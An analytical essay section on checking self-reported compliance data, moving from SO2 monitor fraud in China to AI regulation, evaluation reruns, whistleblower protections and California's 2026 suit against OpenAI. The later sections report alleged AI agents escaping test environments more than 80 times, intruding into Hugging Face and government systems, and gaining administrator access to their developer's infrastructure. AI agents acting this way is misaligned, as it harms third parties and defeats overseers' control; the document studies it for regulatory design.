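Outside evidence is most useful when the firm can't influence it. China tightened its limits on SO₂ from coal power stations in July 2014. The strictest limit, 50 milligrams per cubic metre, applied in "key regions" that included the areas around Beijing and Shanghai. The plants ran their own monitors. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings from before and after July 2014 with measurements from a NASA satellite that detects SO₂ in the air above an area.

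The plants' monitors showed SO₂ concentrations falling by about 14% when the new limits took effect. The satellite data broadly agreed outside the key regions, which is good evidence that many plants did cut their pollution. Plants in the key regions had the most difficulty meeting the limit and so the most to gain from false readings. They also reported large cuts, but the satellite data didn't show a matching fall.

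This pattern is consistent with falsification but doesn't prove it. A satellite can't separate a plant's SO₂ from that of a nearby steelworks, and the key regions have many industrial sites. If a plant produces a fifth of the SO₂ in the area the satellite measures, a 14% cut at the plant lowers the total by less than 3%, which is easy to miss. Also, stack monitors measure concentration, while the satellite responds to the total amount. A plant that cut its concentration by 14% but burned 10% more coal would reduce its total emissions by only about 5%.

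A regulator can therefore use Karplus and colleagues' comparison to decide which regions to inspect, but not to justify a fine against one plant. The comparison also helps honest plants, because agreement with the satellite data gives outsiders a reason to believe their readings.

### Screening reported data for signs of fraud

Regulators can also look for suspicious patterns in the reported data. *Using AI to Identify Fraudulent Environmental Reporting* describes a screening tool that Li and her colleagues built with China's environment ministry. They took 18 months of readings from more than 7,000 factories and calculated how often each factory's data had any of six features, such as long periods of zero pollution, missing values or unusual fluctuations. They then trained a machine learning model on these features and on records of factories that had already been punished.

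The ministry inspected the five factories that the tool ranked most suspicious. At a large steel manufacturer, inspectors found a hidden break in the monitor's intake that let in extra air and diluted the pollution. Two other factories had replaced their monitors just before the inspectors arrived, possibly after a tip-off. A fourth couldn't explain its readings. The fifth had recently upgraded its equipment and reduced its pollution, so it looks like a false alarm.

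Li counts four of the five as fraudulent or suspicious, but the inspectors proved falsification in only one. Nobody inspected a random group of factories for comparison, so the test can't show how much better the tool does than chance. The steelworks case is still a strong result, because its monitor was sending readings automatically and a regulator with only that data could not have proved the intake was broken.

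False alarms are a serious problem when a regulator screens every firm. Suppose 5% of 7,000 factories falsify their data, and a tool flags 80% of them along with 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 280 falsifiers and 665 honest factories, so about 70% of the flagged factories will be honest. The ministry can avoid most of these false alarms by inspecting only the five most suspicious factories, but then at least 345 of the 350 falsifiers will go uninspected. Screening works best for choosing whom to inspect, which is how Li recommends using it.

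Screening is also based mainly on firms that regulators have already caught. A firm that falsifies its data carefully enough to avoid all six features may look more honest than one with an unreliable monitor.

Screening AI developers this way would be harder, because there are few of them and each releases only a few frontier models a year. A regulator could look for an unusual number of evaluation scores just below a danger threshold, like the false readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. But with 20 scores a year, a cluster of three or four could easily be chance.

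### Rerunning published evaluations

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it themselves. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 20% of 500 tasks, and an outsider gets 27% on the same tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 500) = 2.7 percentage points

so the 95% margin is 5.2 points, and the 7-point gap is too large to be luck in independent tasks. It could still come from the harness, the computer or changes to the model since the developer's test, so a gap like this is weak evidence unless the developer has published its settings and tasks.

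Outsiders who rerun a developer's tests are better placed to catch exaggerated abilities than hidden dangers. If a developer claims that its model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems, anyone with the problems can try to reproduce the score. But a public model usually refuses to help with hacking or biological weapons, so an outsider who tests it for those abilities may get a low score even if the developer's version without safeguards would have scored far higher. Models that anyone can download are easier to check because outsiders can retrain them to stop refusing.

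### The victims' own logs

When a model attacks another company, that company has records that the developer doesn't control. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion and stopped it without help, several days before OpenAI realised that its tests were the source. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, whatever its intentions, because Hugging Face already had evidence of it.

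A victim's logs are much better evidence that an attack happened than of who was responsible. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials as well as a previously unknown vulnerability (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). An intruder with a stolen password can look like an ordinary customer, and a company with fewer security staff than Hugging Face might never notice the intrusion. Identifying the attacker may require matching the victim's logs against the developer's record of its models' connections at the same times.

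Secrecy rules make this comparison harder. Illinois will exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, along with summaries of the risks from internal use, unredacted audits, and employees' reports. The state's emergency management agency will publish anonymised totals, starting by 1 January 2029. Confidentiality is reasonable because these reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But a hacked company won't be able to check whether the developer reported the attack or described it accurately. The agency could check by asking known victims for their logs before it accepts a developer's account.

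### Employees who report to the state

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is false. Employees may also know whether the company made an honest mistake, which is the hardest part to prove.

The Illinois law bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the term covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that someone has switched off a monitoring system might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law may still protect them.

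Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers reports to the emergency management agency, the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so it wouldn't settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of two researchers who had been in contact with evaluators. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Officers and directors see these reports at least quarterly, except for reports that accuse them.

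In California, covered employees can themselves sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Neither protection makes up for the career an employee may lose in a small industry. Under American securities law, whistleblowers also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. The same share of California's maximum AI penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for a senior AI researcher.

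### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. No court has ruled on either claim (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

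According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored its experiments. But the state alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

California says in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference doesn't by itself prove deception, because the larger figure may include brief escapes that harmed nobody, and the company may have counted incidents differently in public. The state could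 settle this by examining each incident, but it alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the details and answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand what its models did, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards.

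The state's most striking figure, 80 escapes, came from OpenAI itself. The true number could be higher if the company missed some or left them out, and the state has no complete outside count to compare it with. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court found one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted each deceptive communication as a violation, and the company ended up owing about $302 million.

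California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. This sounds severe, but it adds little deterrence when the chance of proof is low. A firm that loses its gain as well as paying the penalty will still profit from a false report, on average, when

g > p × F / (1 − p)

With a 10% chance of proof and a $1 million penalty, this raises the largest gain deterred from $100,000 to only $111,000. With a 50% chance, the largest gain deterred doubles from $500,000 to $1 million. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than either payment.

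Other developers may conclude from the case that counting their own incidents is dangerous. Based on Kaplow and Shavell's argument, the state could limit this effect by seeking a smaller penalty from a developer that volunteers a full account, and reserving the maximum for one that gives a number and then withholds the details. OpenAI gave its figure while it was already under investigation, so it wouldn't have qualified for the full reduction.

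### When a developer has to tell the government

Governments may depend on developers to tell them about intrusions into government systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If a government doesn't notice such an intrusion, it has to wait for the developer to find and report it.

California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers it. Suppose an agent enters a government website on 20 June and the developer finds the entry in its logs on 10 August. The report would be due on 25 August, 66 days after the intrusion. Under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply, it would be due 54 days after the intrusion. Neither deadline shortens the 51 days before the developer found the intrusion.

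The developer might not have to report such an incident. Latham & Watkins summarise four types of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that read private files on a government server without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone would probably fall outside all four. California's legislature narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that cause actual harm before passing it. OpenAI may therefore have been legally allowed to keep some of its 80 incidents from the state.

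To prove that a developer reported an intrusion late, the regulator needs to know when the developer discovered it. The evidence is likely to be an internal message or a record of someone searching the logs, and the developer holds both. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers a reason not to look. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring developers to search their logs for intrusions every week and record the date and result of each search. A developer that skipped the searches would then break a rule that is much easier to enforce than the deadline.

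### Unreleased models and internal use

Outsiders can't rerun a test on a model they don't have, and if the model attacks only its developer, no outside victim will have logs. The complaint alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI could have kept that incident within the company much more easily than the attack on Hugging Face.

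Electricity and chip records can show that a developer is running a large amount of computation, but not that an agent has just disabled its own monitoring. Employees and embedded evaluators are the people most likely to know that. An attorney general can demand documents, but usually has to suspect something first. The dispute over OpenAI's answers shows how slow the process can be, even after a very public incident.

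The chance of proof is therefore lowest for the reports that outsiders most need to check. If that chance is 10% for a false claim about a released model and 1% for one about internal use, the penalty for the claim about internal use must be ten times as large to deter the same gain. California, New York and Illinois set the same maximum penalty for both. At a 1% chance of proof, a $1 million penalty deters only gains below $10,000.
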